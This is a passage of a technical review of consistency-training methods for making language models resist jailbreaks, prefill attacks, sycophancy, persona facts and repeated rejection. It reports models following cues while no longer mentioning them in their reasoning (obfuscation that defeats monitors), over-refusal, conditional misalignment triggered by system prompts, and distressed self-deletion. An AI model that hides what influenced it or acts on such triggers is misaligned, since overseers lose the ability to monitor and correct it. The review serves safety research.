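The appendices suggest several causes. One is the output format, because gpt-oss-20b writes its reasoning and its final answer in separate channels. While preparing the sycophancy data, Han and colleagues found examples where the original model had run out of space before finishing its reasoning, and the software had labeled the unfinished reasoning as a final answer. Training on these examples taught the student to skip its reasoning, and the student collapsed. Removing them left 12,266 of the 14,222 examples. The appendices describe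 no such check for the jailbreak data.

The appendices also list no harmless prompts in the jailbreak training for either method, so every good target was a refusal. This may have hurt BCT more. OPCT's training signal fades once the student refuses as the teacher would, in any wording the teacher assigns high probability. BCT trained on one fixed answer per prompt for five to nine passes through the data, and its loss reaches zero only when the model assigns that exact text a probability of 1. In earlier work, Irpan and colleagues made a single pass over at least 830 examples.

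The training settings also differed. BCT's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ on all three models, ten times OPCT's. On gpt-oss-20b, BCT made nine passes in batches of 8, while OPCT made five passes in batches of 32, so BCT made about seven times as many updates. Learning rate times number of updates is a crude measure of how far training can move the weights. By that measure, BCT could move gpt-oss-20b, the model that collapsed, about 70 times as far as OPCT, compared with 5 times on Qwen3-8B and 1.4 times on Qwen3-4B.

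A controlled study supports the suspicion about learning rates. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to imitate 8-billion-parameter teachers and varied the learning rate, the KL direction and the source of the answers separately. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they fell by 11 to 14 points, whichever model wrote the answers. Piskorz and colleagues updated all the weights, while Han and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, an approach that usually tolerates higher learning rates.

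A high learning rate isn't always harmful, though. In the safety-fact runs on gpt-oss-20b, OPCT used ten times the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning, yet the two models' capability scores were within the margin of error of each other. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that BCT and three related methods kept accuracy close to its original level on five models, for both jailbreak and sycophancy training. The collapse of gpt-oss-20b therefore looks more like the result of one training recipe than a property of BCT's loss. Reading a few dozen of its failed answers would show whether it was refusing or producing broken output.

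### Two changes at once

Even with equal settings, the comparison could not show why OPCT works better. BCT trains on the teacher's answers with forward KL, or a sharpened version of it, while OPCT trains on the student's answers with reverse KL. Either the change in answers or the change in loss could be responsible for the gains.

In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with each combination of KL direction and text source, and measured the entropy of its answers. Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of KL direction. If OPCT makes refusals more uniform, reverse KL is therefore a more likely cause than training on the model's own answers.

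They also found that reverse KL can make entropy collapse when the teacher is a running average of the student, because each loss of variety in the student carries over to the next teacher. OPCT prevents this feedback by keeping the teacher frozen. When student and teacher nearly agree, forward and reverse KL give almost the same gradient, so the choice between them should matter much more on jailbreaks than on ordinary prompts.

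Piskorz and colleagues found that forward KL reached 71% to 73% accuracy on the trained task with either source of answers. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and worked better on the student's own text. The best results from the two sources were almost equal. With both directions of KL, though, using the student's own text improved performance on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle than those in training, a benefit that resembles OPCT's results under adaptive attack.

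This conflicts with part of what Chen and colleagues concluded about forgetting. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning did well on the new task only at a high learning rate, which caused a lot of forgetting. A low rate reduced forgetting, but the model didn't catch up on the new task even after ten passes. The results may differ because Piskorz and colleagues trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which carry more information than a single written answer. If so, BCT's weakness may come partly from training on one sampled answer, which is a third difference from OPCT.

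The closest safety experiment is OPSA, from *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Its teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an added instruction to refuse harmful prompts and help with harmless ones. The comparison method, ThinkSafe, fine-tunes on fixed answers that the original model wrote. Both methods used the same harmful and harmless prompts, the same learning rate and three passes through the data.

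Across five models, OPSA scored on average 4.0 points higher than ThinkSafe on a combined safety measure and 3.0 points higher on reasoning and coding. The safety measure includes over-refusal, which fell on average. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, the refusal rate for harmless prompts in jailbreak form rose from 7.6% to 20.8%. OPSA did better on all five models when the attacker supplied the start of the answer, but worse on three of them under PAIR. On-policy training by itself therefore doesn't explain OPCT's near-perfect results against adaptive attacks.

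Fu and colleagues also changed only the direction of the KL, on Qwen3-0.6B:

| Training on Qwen3-0.6B | Harmful answers (%) | Needless refusals (%) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers (ThinkSafe) | 19.0 | 14.8 | 82.7 |
| Own answers, forward KL | 11.8 | 10.3 | 88.8 |
| Own answers, reverse KL | 13.6 | 8.5 | 88.5 |

Training on the student's own answers improved the score by about 6 points with either forward or reverse KL, and the choice between them made a difference of 0.3. Forward KL led to somewhat fewer harmful answers but somewhat more needless refusals than reverse KL. This is the best available evidence that OPCT's safety gains come more from using the student's own answers than from reverse KL. However, it comes from one very small model, and the fixed-answer method also lacked the token-by-token scores and the instruction to be helpful.

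Kirkby and O'Neill (2026), in *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, kept the teacher and objective the same and changed only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. They gave the teacher a written set of principles and used safety prompts for training. On 50 nonsensical questions that a careful model should challenge, Qwen3-4B improved when it trained on its own answers but not when it trained on the teacher's. The objective was reverse KL, which Piskorz and colleagues found to depend heavily on the student's own text, so the result might not hold for forward KL.

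### A comparison that would separate them

Han and colleagues acknowledge that their three benchmarks leave out coding, long documents and conversation quality, and that they didn't compare OPCT with DPO or with reinforcement learning on a safety reward. OPCT also needs more compute, taking about 16 hours to train the three jailbreak models, compared with 20 minutes for BCT. OPCT can only teach what the teacher already does when given the better prompt. Fu and colleagues measured this limit and found that the more often an instruction turned the teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones, the less harmful the student was after training.

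A cleaner experiment would train the same model in four ways, pairing forward or reverse KL with either the teacher's or the student's answers. All four would use the frozen model's full probabilities on the clean prompt, the same wrapped prompts and the same number of updates. Half of the prompts should be harmless requests in the same wrappers. A fifth arm would use ordinary BCT, which trains on a single written answer per prompt, to show how much the full probabilities contribute. Each arm would need its own search over learning rates, because reverse KL is more sensitive to them.

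Researchers should then compare the arms at equal attack success under an adaptive attacker. They should measure over-refusal of harmless role-play and performance on general benchmarks, counting refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. If both arms that train on the student's answers did better, that would justify the extra compute needed to generate text throughout training. If the arms differed little once each had a suitable learning rate, a developer could keep BCT's fixed answers, which take less compute, and put the effort into harmless data instead.

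## Matching the rate of one behaviour instead of the whole answer

BCT and OPCT both train a model to write what it would have written without the wrapper, which includes not mentioning the wrapper. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds someone else's argument for option B. The model might find a flaw in the argument and choose C, or find it convincing and choose B. In both cases, readers can see from its reasoning that it considered the argument. BCT's target text never refers to the argument, so the loss penalises both kinds of mention. The model can therefore lower its loss by no longer mentioning the argument, even if it still follows it.

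*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, by Imran, Gupta and colleagues, calls this *obfuscation*. Capability benchmarks can't detect it, and sycophancy tests miss it if they only check the final answer. It is a serious problem for developers who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Imran and colleagues propose rate matching consistency training (RMCT), which trains a model to show one chosen behaviour, the *trait*, equally often with and without the cue, and doesn't constrain the rest of the answer.

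### Rewarding a change in the rate

In RMCT, the model writes N answers to the cued prompt and N to the clean one. A classifier gives each answer T = 1 if it shows the trait and T = 0 if not. In the sycophancy experiments, the trait is choosing the option that the cue favours. If p_x is the share of answers with the trait on the cued prompt and p_ref the share on the clean prompt, each answer to the cued prompt gets the reward

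r = −(p_x − p_ref)(T − p_x)

Suppose the model chooses the favoured option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer without the trait gets −0.35 × (0 − 0.40) = +0.14, and an answer with it gets −0.35 × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21. The average reward is zero, and both rewards shrink toward zero as the rates converge. If the cued rate fell below 5%, the signs would reverse and training would encourage the trait.

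The reward r is derived from the loss ½(p_x − p_ref)², with p_ref held constant. The gradient of this loss is (p_x − p_ref) times the gradient of p_x, and the gradient of p_x is the average over answers of (T − p_x) times the gradient of ln p(y | x). Reinforcing each answer in proportion to r therefore lowers the loss. This loss includes no KL divergence between whole answers, but a separate, weak KL penalty keeps the model near a fixed reference. Estimating the rates from samples adds an error of order 1/N. At N = 128, an estimate of a 40% rate has a standard error of about 4 points.

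The reinforcement-learning algorithm then divides the rewards by their standard deviation. If it did this separately for each question, a gap of 1 point would have as much effect as a gap of 35. According to Gupta and colleagues, who ran the original training code, the standard deviation is calculated over a batch of four questions, so larger gaps still have more effect within a batch.

### Swayed without saying so

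Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b on one cue, an argument for a wrong option. They tested six cues on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The five untrained cues were:

- a suggested answer
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- a wrong answer planted in the assistant's previous turn
- example questions with wrong labels
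- example questions in which a black square marks the right option, followed by a test question in which it marks a wrong one

The *switch rate* is the share of questions on which adding the cue changes the model's answer to the favoured option. Both methods significantly reduced it for the trained cue, and BCT reduced it more. On the untrained cues, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only RMCT reduced the average switch rate on gpt-oss-20b, mainly because BCT made that model more likely to stick to the planted answer.

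Imran and colleagues measured obfuscation on the questions where the cue had switched the answer. Their verbalisation rate is the share of those responses with any text that would make no sense without the cue. BCT lowered this rate substantially on both models, for the trained cue and for the average of the untrained ones. A control model trained for agreement between two copies of the clean prompt stayed close to the original rate, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the drop. The clearest evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b, because after BCT the untrained cues switched its answers about as often as before, but it mentioned them less.

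RMCT did not significantly lower the verbalisation rate for any untrained cue, and on gpt-oss-20b the average rate rose. But for the trained cue, gpt-oss-20b mentioned the argument significantly less after RMCT. Imran and colleagues warn that this can happen when the trait and mentions of the cue tend to occur together. Suppose that 36 of the 40 answers that follow the argument mention it, but only 24 of the 60 that resist it do. With the rewards above, answers that mention the argument receive −0.07 on average and the others receive +0.105, so training discourages verbalisation even though the reward never refers to it.

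Chance may also have contributed to the drop in verbalisation. Each switch compares one sampled answer with the cue to one without it, so a model that guesses will sometimes switch at random. As training removes the switches that the cue causes, random ones become a larger share of those that remain, and the model would be less likely to mention the cue in random switches. This can't explain BCT's effect on Llama's untrained cues, since RMCT reduced switching there by the same amount without a significant drop in verbalisation.

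The measure counts even indirect references, so it probably overstates what a monitor that doesn't know the cue would notice. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a second model reads only the reasoning and judges whether the first model adjusted its answer to suit the user. Some of the cues are implicit, such as emails or a browsing history that reveal the user's politics. That test would better show whether RMCT keeps reasoning useful to a monitor.

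### A weaker replication and a higher price

Gupta and colleagues, whose first author also worked on RMCT, repeated the experiment with the original code and recalculated the earlier results from the released logs. The model is presumably Llama 3.1 8B, since both papers used it. The switch rates are percentages, and the logged figures come from the first of two evaluation passes:

| Run | Learning rate | Trained cue | Untrained cues |
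|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.0 | 41.9 |
| Original run | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 32.5 | 43.8 |
| Original run | 2.86 × 10⁻⁴ | 14.1 | 32.0 |
| Replication | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 49.7 | 41.4 |
| Replication | 2.86 × 10⁻⁴ | 36.2 | 37.5 |

The replication reproduced the direction of the effect but not its size. At the higher learning rate, the replication's 95% interval for the trained cue is 28.4% to 44.9%, well above the original 14.1%. Gupta and colleagues suggest the gap could come from variation between such short runs, rounding when they merged the trained weights into the model, or a different step size in the original training service. At the lower learning rate, neither run clearly reduced the effect of untrained cues. The main results in the RMCT paper pool three learning rates, which hides this difference.

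Some of the remaining switches are noise. If a model picks a given wrong option 15% of the time whatever the prompt, and its answers are independent, it will pick something else first and that option second on about 13% of questions (0.85 × 0.15). A switch rate of 14% could therefore mean that the cue now has almost no influence.

RMCT needs far fewer prompts than BCT but more computation for each one. Imran and colleagues found that BCT needed at least 2,000 prompts to reduce switching significantly, while RMCT did so with 64. But RMCT generated 128 answers with the cue and 128 without it for each prompt, or 16,384 in total, each up to 20,480 tokens long. Half of these answers serve only to estimate p_ref. BCT used 4,096 training examples, half of them ordinary instructions. RMCT makes most sense when suitable prompts are scarce or when developers need to read the model's reasoning.

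### What a single trait leaves unprotected

The freedom that lets a model keep mentioning the cue also lets other behaviour change. If a model always answers "D", it chooses the favoured option equally often with and without the cue, so RMCT's loss is zero. Gupta and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models to give a single letter without reasoning. The table shows how often a wrong cue changed a correct answer to the favoured option, and how often each trained model gave its most common letter on clean questions. All figures are percentages:

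| Model | Training | Trained cue | Untrained cues | Most common letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 55.5 | 42.1 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BCT | 35.0 | 42.1 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ACT | 23.6 | 32.6 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMCT | 4.2 | 18.8 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 49.0 | 54.6 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 31 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 54 |
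| Gemma 2 2B | RMCT with anchor reward | 14.3 | 35.1 | 30 |

RMCT has the lowest rates of cue following on both models, but the Gemma result is misleading. After RMCT, Gemma answered "D" to more than half of the clean questions, and a model that leans towards "D" will seldom follow a cue towards "A". When Gupta and colleagues gave the original Gemma a similar preference for "D", RMCT's advantage over BCT on untrained cues mostly disappeared. Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed (45.4% before and 45.8% after), so an accuracy benchmark would not have revealed the problem. At higher learning rates, Gemma collapsed to answering with a single letter.

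On Llama, RMCT kept its lead under the same check. RMCT's effect also depended less on where the cue appeared. When the cue was at the very end of the prompt, RMCT removed 62% of its harmful influence, while ACT did little. But like the other methods, RMCT reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones.

The anchor reward in the last row is an optional part of RMCT. It applies to answers on the clean prompt and has the same form as the main reward, with the original model's rate in place of p_ref:

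r_anchor = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

Here p is the current rate on the clean prompt and p₀ is the rate before training. Imran and colleagues left this term out because they chose the favoured option at random from the wrong ones, so p_ref could drift only if the model's answers shifted overall. Gemma's answers did shift overall, though in a run with about 19 times as many updates. The anchor reward brought the share of the most common letter down to 30% at a learning rate ten times as high, but the model still collapsed at higher learning rates. The term penalises changes only in the rate of the chosen trait, so a model could become vague or careless without penalty.

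The original experiments can't rule out such damage. On clean questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Llama's accuracy rose from 13% before training to 18% after RMCT, and gpt-oss-20b's fell from 11% to 10%. Accuracy this low leaves little room for a decline, so tests of easier questions, instruction following and answer quality would be more informative.

### Reference rates without a clean prompt

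RMCT needs only a target rate, whereas BCT needs a clean prompt to supply its target answer. RMCT can therefore compare versions of a task that differ in a feature that developers can't remove, such as the language the model reasons in. Developers choose which versions count as references and how to combine their rates.

Suppose a model shows an unwanted trait 10%, 20% and 60% of the time on three versions of a task. If all three versions serve as references and the target is their mean rate, 30%, training lowers the highest rate but raises the other two. If the target is the minimum, training pulls the higher rates down towards 10%. However, the minimum of noisy estimates is biased downwards. If all three true rates were 20% and each was estimated from 128 samples, the lowest estimate would average about 17%, so training would keep lowering the rate even when the versions already agreed.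 This extra reduction may be welcome for sycophancy, but it would be harmful if the trait were refusing a dangerous request.

### What a refusal version would need

Imran and colleagues tested RMCT only on sycophancy and list jailbreaks as future work. The formula can also be applied with refusal as the trait. If the model refuses the plain shoplifting request 99% of the time and the film version 40%, a refusal of the film version gets +0.35 and compliance gets −0.24. If the model refuses the store-detective scene 30% of the time but the same question without the scene only 2%, an answer to the scene gets +0.08 and a refusal gets −0.20. The formula therefore also discourages over-refusal, provided the training data includes harmless wrapped prompts whose clean versions the model answers.

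Many refusal rewards lack this balance. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one designed to encourage over-refusal, which gives +2 for refusing an ambiguous request and +0.5 for answering it. RMCT would also let the model stay in character while it refuses, because the reward doesn't depend on style.

Recognising a refusal is harder than reading an option letter. A yes/no classifier must label a safe partial answer as either a refusal or not, and training may exploit the classifier's mistakes. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a shutdown that refuses even safe related requests. RMCT can match the rates of all five levels by adding up a separate reward for each, but this treats a change from level 5 to level 4 as no smaller than a change from level 5 to level 1. Matching the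 share of answers at or below each level would account for the order of the levels.

Harmless prompts would also need a reward for answer quality, because a useless attempt still counts as compliance. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages a helpfulness score with a judge's verdict on refusal. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model to act consistently with its own stated rules and adds a reward for engaging with requests that those rules don't forbid. Its judge accepts even flawed or incomplete attempts, so this reward would discourage needless refusals but wouldn't protect answer quality.

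RMCT also has trouble with jailbreaks that almost always work. If all 128 answers comply, then T equals p_x for every answer and every reward is zero. Even when the model refuses 1% of the time, there is a 28% chance that 128 samples will contain no refusal. BCT doesn't have this problem because it supplies the refusal from the clean prompt. A developer could run BCT only until refusals start to appear and then switch to RMCT, but would need to check whether the first stage had taught the model to stop mentioning the wrapper.

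## Where in the network to enforce agreement, and against which pressures

BCT, OPCT and RMCT compare what a model writes, while ACT compares the activations that pass between its layers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, by Gautam, Shah and colleagues, adds two more internal quantities to match and tests consistency training against four pressures besides jailbreaks and user opinions.

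### Two new losses

In each layer of a language model, a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately, after the attention heads have gathered information from earlier tokens. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares activations inside the MLP on the tokens that the clean and wrapped prompts share:

L = E[ average over l and t of ( 1 − cos( m(x′)ₗ,ₜ , m₀(x)ₗ,ₜ ) ) ]

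Here m denotes the MLP activations of the model in training at layer l and token t, m₀ denotes those of the original model, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine ignores magnitude, so if the clean activations were (3, 4) and the wrapped ones (6, 8), this loss would be 0, while the squared distance would be 25. Training changes only the attention weights, so the attention layers have to pass similar information to the frozen MLPs with and without the wrapper.

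Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how much weight attention heads give each token in the clean and wrapped prompts. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones. The weights sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution. AttCT averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and wrapped distributions over all heads, tokens and layers.

KL divergence is awkward here because many attention weights are zero. Suppose a head splits its weight 70/30 between two words on the clean prompt, but on the wrapped prompt gives them 35% and 15% and gives the other 50% to a third word. Reverse KL is infinite because the clean distribution gives the third word no weight. Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22 nats, and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, but the method still has a fixed reference because the clean distribution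 always comes from the original model.

Gautam and colleagues chose this divergence after comparing seven losses over 5,000 training steps. Squared-error losses ran into the hundreds, and a loss on the attention outputs grew exponentially in later layers. Jensen–Shannon losses stayed near 0.01 and fell most smoothly. They compared training curves and not how well each model resisted sycophancy, so the results support the choice only for its stability.

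The MLPCT comparison measured sycophancy by the *bias effect*, which is how much more often a model picks a wrong option when the prompt favours it. On Gemma 3 4B, cosine distance removed 87% of this effect and plain squared error removed 69%.

Adding a retain loss made AttCT less effective at reducing bias. Gautam and colleagues penalized reverse KL divergence from the original model on ordinary instructions, hoping to fix incoherent output that they later traced to a bug. The bias effect on held-out questions was 2.3 percentage points without the retain loss, 10.2 at the lowest mixing ratio, and 27.9 at the highest.

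### Results by pressure

The table gives one measure for each pressure, and lower is better in every row. The first two rows are averages over five models, the third and fifth come from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and the fourth comes from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Pressure and measure | Original | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: bias effect relative to original | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
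| Jailbreaks: ClearHarm ASR (%) | 35 | 36 | – | 37 | 27 |
| Persona facts: harmful identities adopted (%) | 93 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| Prefilled answers: added compliance (%) | 52 | 0 | 50 | – | 46 |
| Repeated rejection: distressed replies at turn 20, puzzles (%) | 89 | 0 | 87 | 95 | 91 |

On sycophancy, the three internal methods did far better than BCT. Irpan and colleagues had found BCT and ACT about equally good, so BCT's weak result may come from the training settings used here. The near-perfect scores apply only to multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer. On a separate set of opinion questions, the original models agreed with the user 90% of the time and the trained models 78% to 84% of the time. A model with no sycophancy would agree 50% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found that AttCT, like ACT, removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence of hints at the very end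 of the prompt.

Only AttCT lowered the average ASR on jailbreaks, but it did not help every model. It lowered ASR on ClearHarm from 49% to 24% for Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% for Qwen3-4B, which had been the safest model. BCT left Gemma 3 27B at 51%, although it had protected the same model well in experiments by Irpan and colleagues. The paper does not report over-refusal rates for these models.

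### Persona facts

A model that reads enough harmless biographical facts about someone can start to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues trained a model on 200 prompts containing facts about Hitler, plus 200 ordinary instructions. For the Hitler prompts, the targets were the model's answers to the same questions without those facts. They tested the model on 44 historical and fictional figures, 20 of them harmless, and a judge scored the answers' safety from 0 to 100.

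With 32 facts in the prompt, the original model took on harmful identities 93% of the time and its answers scored 11. After BCT or MLPCT, it never took them on, and its answers scored 100. With harmless figures such as Einstein, the original model's answers scored 90, which BCT raised to 100 and MLPCT lowered to 60. Gautam and colleagues conclude that BCT preserves the model's ability to engage with harmless biographical material and that MLPCT damages it.

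That conclusion is too generous to BCT because the safety score does not count lost helpfulness on harmless identities. The BCT model went from adopting these 97% of the time to 0%, so a teacher who wanted a conversation with Einstein would no longer get one. Training on Gandhi instead of Hitler gave the same result, because BCT had taught the model to ignore all such facts. AttCT was more selective, with a score of 98 and harmless figures adopted 52% of the time, but the model still adopted about half of the harmful ones.

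The four test questions were also among the 19 training questions, so the result shows that BCT generalises to new personas but not that it generalises to new questions.

### When the fault appears in the answer

MLPCT, ACT and AttCT get no training signal from a *prefill attack*, in which the attacker supplies the start of the answer. These methods compare the model's states on the prompt, and each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The prompt's states are therefore the same with and without the prefill, so the loss is zero however the model answers.

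BCT can act on the answer itself. In this version, the anchor is the original model's distribution over the first word of its answer to the plain request. Training pulls the prediction at every position in the prefill towards that distribution, so the model can start a refusal at any point in it. A small additional loss trains on refusals from a public dataset, so the improvement does not come from consistency alone.

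The measure in the table is compliance with the prefill minus compliance without it. BCT reduced this from 52% to 0% on Llama and from 36% to 0% on Gemma 3 27B, measured on 50 test prefills. A summary in the paper also lists 0% for MLPCT, but that run included the BCT loss. ACT raised the figure to 80% on Gemma, which is hard to explain if its loss gave no signal. Like ASR, this measure should be reported with an over-refusal test.

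Repeated rejection is a different problem because the pressure builds over a conversation. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, found that Gemma and Gemini models write increasingly distressed text when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Gautam and colleagues extended the test to 20 turns and told Gemma 3 27B that it could issue a command to delete itself. The model issued the command in 42% of conversations that began with everyday requests and 47% of those about puzzles.

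Changing the conversation did not solve this. Shah's earlier account of the experiment, *gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, reports that encouraging feedback reduced self-deletion about fourfold on the puzzles, but the conversations that reached turn 20 ended with more distress than under neutral rejection. When Shah rewrote the model's earlier replies to be calm, the distress returned within five to seven turns.

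For BCT, the wrapped prompt was the conversation so far, and the target was the model's calm answer to the opening question. Another model sometimes edited the answer's tone. After training on 1,868 such pairs, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary instruction data, self-deletion fell to 2% on everyday requests and 0% on puzzles. A control trained only on ordinary instructions deleted itself in 18% of conversations with everyday requests and 9% of those with puzzles.

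The internal methods failed because most of the tokens their losses covered had no counterpart to match in the clean prompt. The losses covered the question, the latest answer and the latest rejection, but the clean prompt contains only the question.

BCT's training target is the model's first answer, which the user rejects whether or not it is right. Training could therefore teach the model to calmly repeat a mistake after a justified correction, which the experiments did not test. The judge also scores only the text, so a low score could mean that the model has stopped expressing distress while whatever produces the distress remains.

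*Gemma Needs Help* had already reduced the distress with DPO on 280 pairs of answers, but Gautam and colleagues did not include DPO in their comparison. The problem may be specific to one generation of models. Dhoot and Shah, in *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, found much less distress and no self-deletion in Gemma 4, but they don't know what changed.

### Learned triggers

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to train the model with a system prompt that describes the bad behaviour. The model then tends to behave badly only when a similar prompt is present.

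That leaves behind a trigger that can bring the behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that even harmless prompts of a similar form, or prompts with the opposite meaning, could do this. Diluting the bad data also hid the problem without removing it. GPT-4o fine-tuned on data containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt resembled the training context. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not remove this conditional misalignment either.

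BCT suits this case because the model already behaves well without the inoculation prompt. Gautam and colleagues collected about 200 answers that each inoculated model gave without the prompt, then trained the model to give the same answers with it. On three models fine-tuned on reckless sports advice, the rate of misaligned answers under the prompt fell from 29–40% to nearly zero. Training on the same amount of ordinary instruction data only partly reduced it.

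The effect carried over to paraphrases and indirect versions of the trigger, which produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time on the sports models. A blunt instruction to be malicious still worked more often on models trained on bad medical or financial advice. All the training examples reward the model for ignoring its system prompt, so a developer would need to check that it still follows legitimate prompts. The paper doesn't report such a test.

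### Transfer between pressures

Gautam and colleagues took three trained versions of Gemma 3 27B and tested each against pressures it had not trained on:

| Training | Sycophancy ratio | ClearHarm, labelled ASR | Distress score, puzzles (0–10) | Added compliance from prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
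| BCT on repeated rejection | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

By these figures, BCT on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, even though the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. Gautam and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks and sycophancy prompts both present a confident but misleading context, so learning to resist one helps a model resist the other. The same run cut the distress score to 0.81, compared with 3.20 for the instruction-trained control.

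However, this run left jailbreaks as successful as before, so whatever transferred was not a defence against them. It may be a more general effect of training on the model's own clean answers, which also reduced bias in the control run by Chua and colleagues.

The sycophancy column may also mix units. MLPCT's 0.04 matches the bias effect remaining after training in a more detailed table. Dividing that effect by the original 0.267 gives a ratio of 0.15. If 0.42 were also an effect rather than a ratio, jailbreak training would have made sycophancy worse. The prefill column is similarly uncertain, because the same model's baseline was 0.36 on another set of prefills, and compared with that baseline there would be almost no transfer.

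The most alarming result is that jailbreak success appears to rise from 0.49 to 0.87 after BCT on repeated rejection. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation set. A model trained only to stay calm and keep engaging when a user repeatedly rejects its answers might also keep engaging when a user asks for something dangerous, instead of refusing.

The argument is sound, but the number probably means the opposite, that the training made the model much safer. The paper's appendix and Shah both give 0.49 and 0.87 as the share of harmful requests that the model *refused* before and after training. On that reading, about 16 of the 38 points would come from fine-tuning alone, since the instruction-trained control reached 0.65. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT on the same conversations lowered refusal to between 0.34 and 0.39.

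Two other results from the same BCT model fit the explanation better. Its bias effect rose by 14.4 points when the prompt contained an argument for a wrong answer, a case where the model should disagree. When persona facts came after the question, its average safety score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, although Shah earlier reported no significant change on that test.

### A shared direction

Gautam and colleagues also compared how sycophancy training with each method changed activations inside Gemma 3 4B. They averaged the difference between the original and trained models' activations over the same 300 prompts to get a direction for each method. In a middle layer, the directions for ACT, MLPCT and AttCT were similar, with cosines of about 0.75 to 0.79, while BCT's direction was unrelated to them. In a deeper layer, BCT's direction was partly opposite to the other three.

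All four methods worked through the *residual stream*, the running total of activations to which each layer adds. Cancelling the change to the stream at one middle layer removed nearly all its effect on the answers. Copying a single later activation from the ACT model into the original model corrected 78% of the answers that the original had got wrong and the ACT model had got right.

The paper concludes that BCT is "mechanistically distinct", as Irpan, Turner and colleagues had inferred from training curves. But BCT hardly worked on this model, where the bias effect was 0.520 before training and 0.524 after. The paper is therefore comparing three successful fixes with a failed one, so a difference in direction is unsurprising.

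Gupta and colleagues offer a better test because BCT did work on Gemma 2 2B in their experiments. They copied attention weights from each trained model into the original, one block of layers at a time. For BCT, ACT and AttCT, the improvement came mainly from layers before the heads that carry the hint to the answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the layers after those heads reproduced a quarter of BCT's corrections but at most 8% of those from ACT and AttCT.

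If the methods did learn different fixes, combining them might help. Gautam and colleagues trained against sycophancy with pairs of losses, either alternating them or applying one after the other, and the pairs rarely beat the better loss alone. None of these pairs included BCT. They did combine BCT with MLPCT against prefills, but BCT alone had already reduced the added compliance to 0%, so that run could not show a further gain.

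### Was general ability unchanged?

The paper says that every trained model stayed "within ±0.02%" of the original on a subsample of MMLU and MT-Bench. The appendix it cites for this instead uses 500 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (common sense) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Llama's average fell from 43.6% to 42.3% after jailbreak training with AttCT, a loss of 1.3 percentage points. The stated limit was presumably meant to be ±0.02 as a fraction, or two percentage points.

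The Gemma figures look wrong in another way. All 16 combinations of two models, four methods and two kinds of training match the original score to three decimal places. Sycophancy training with the same methods changed Gemma's MMLU scores by up to 1.5 points, so this evaluation may have run without the trained weights.

Some runs caused larger drops in capability. After training on repeated rejection, accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions fell from 78.6% to 77.5% with BCT and to between 74.3% and 74.9% with the internal methods. The MT-Bench score fell from 9.48 to 9.10 with BCT. Prefill training with ACT lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 59.4% to 50.6%.

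The amount of harmless data also varied. Persona training and BCT on repeated rejection mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instructions, while the main AttCT runs on sycophancy used none. None of these results resembles the collapse of gpt-oss-20b under BCT, but these benchmarks would not show whether a model had become unwilling to play a harmless role or follow an unusual system prompt.

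## Consistency training on models that already misbehave

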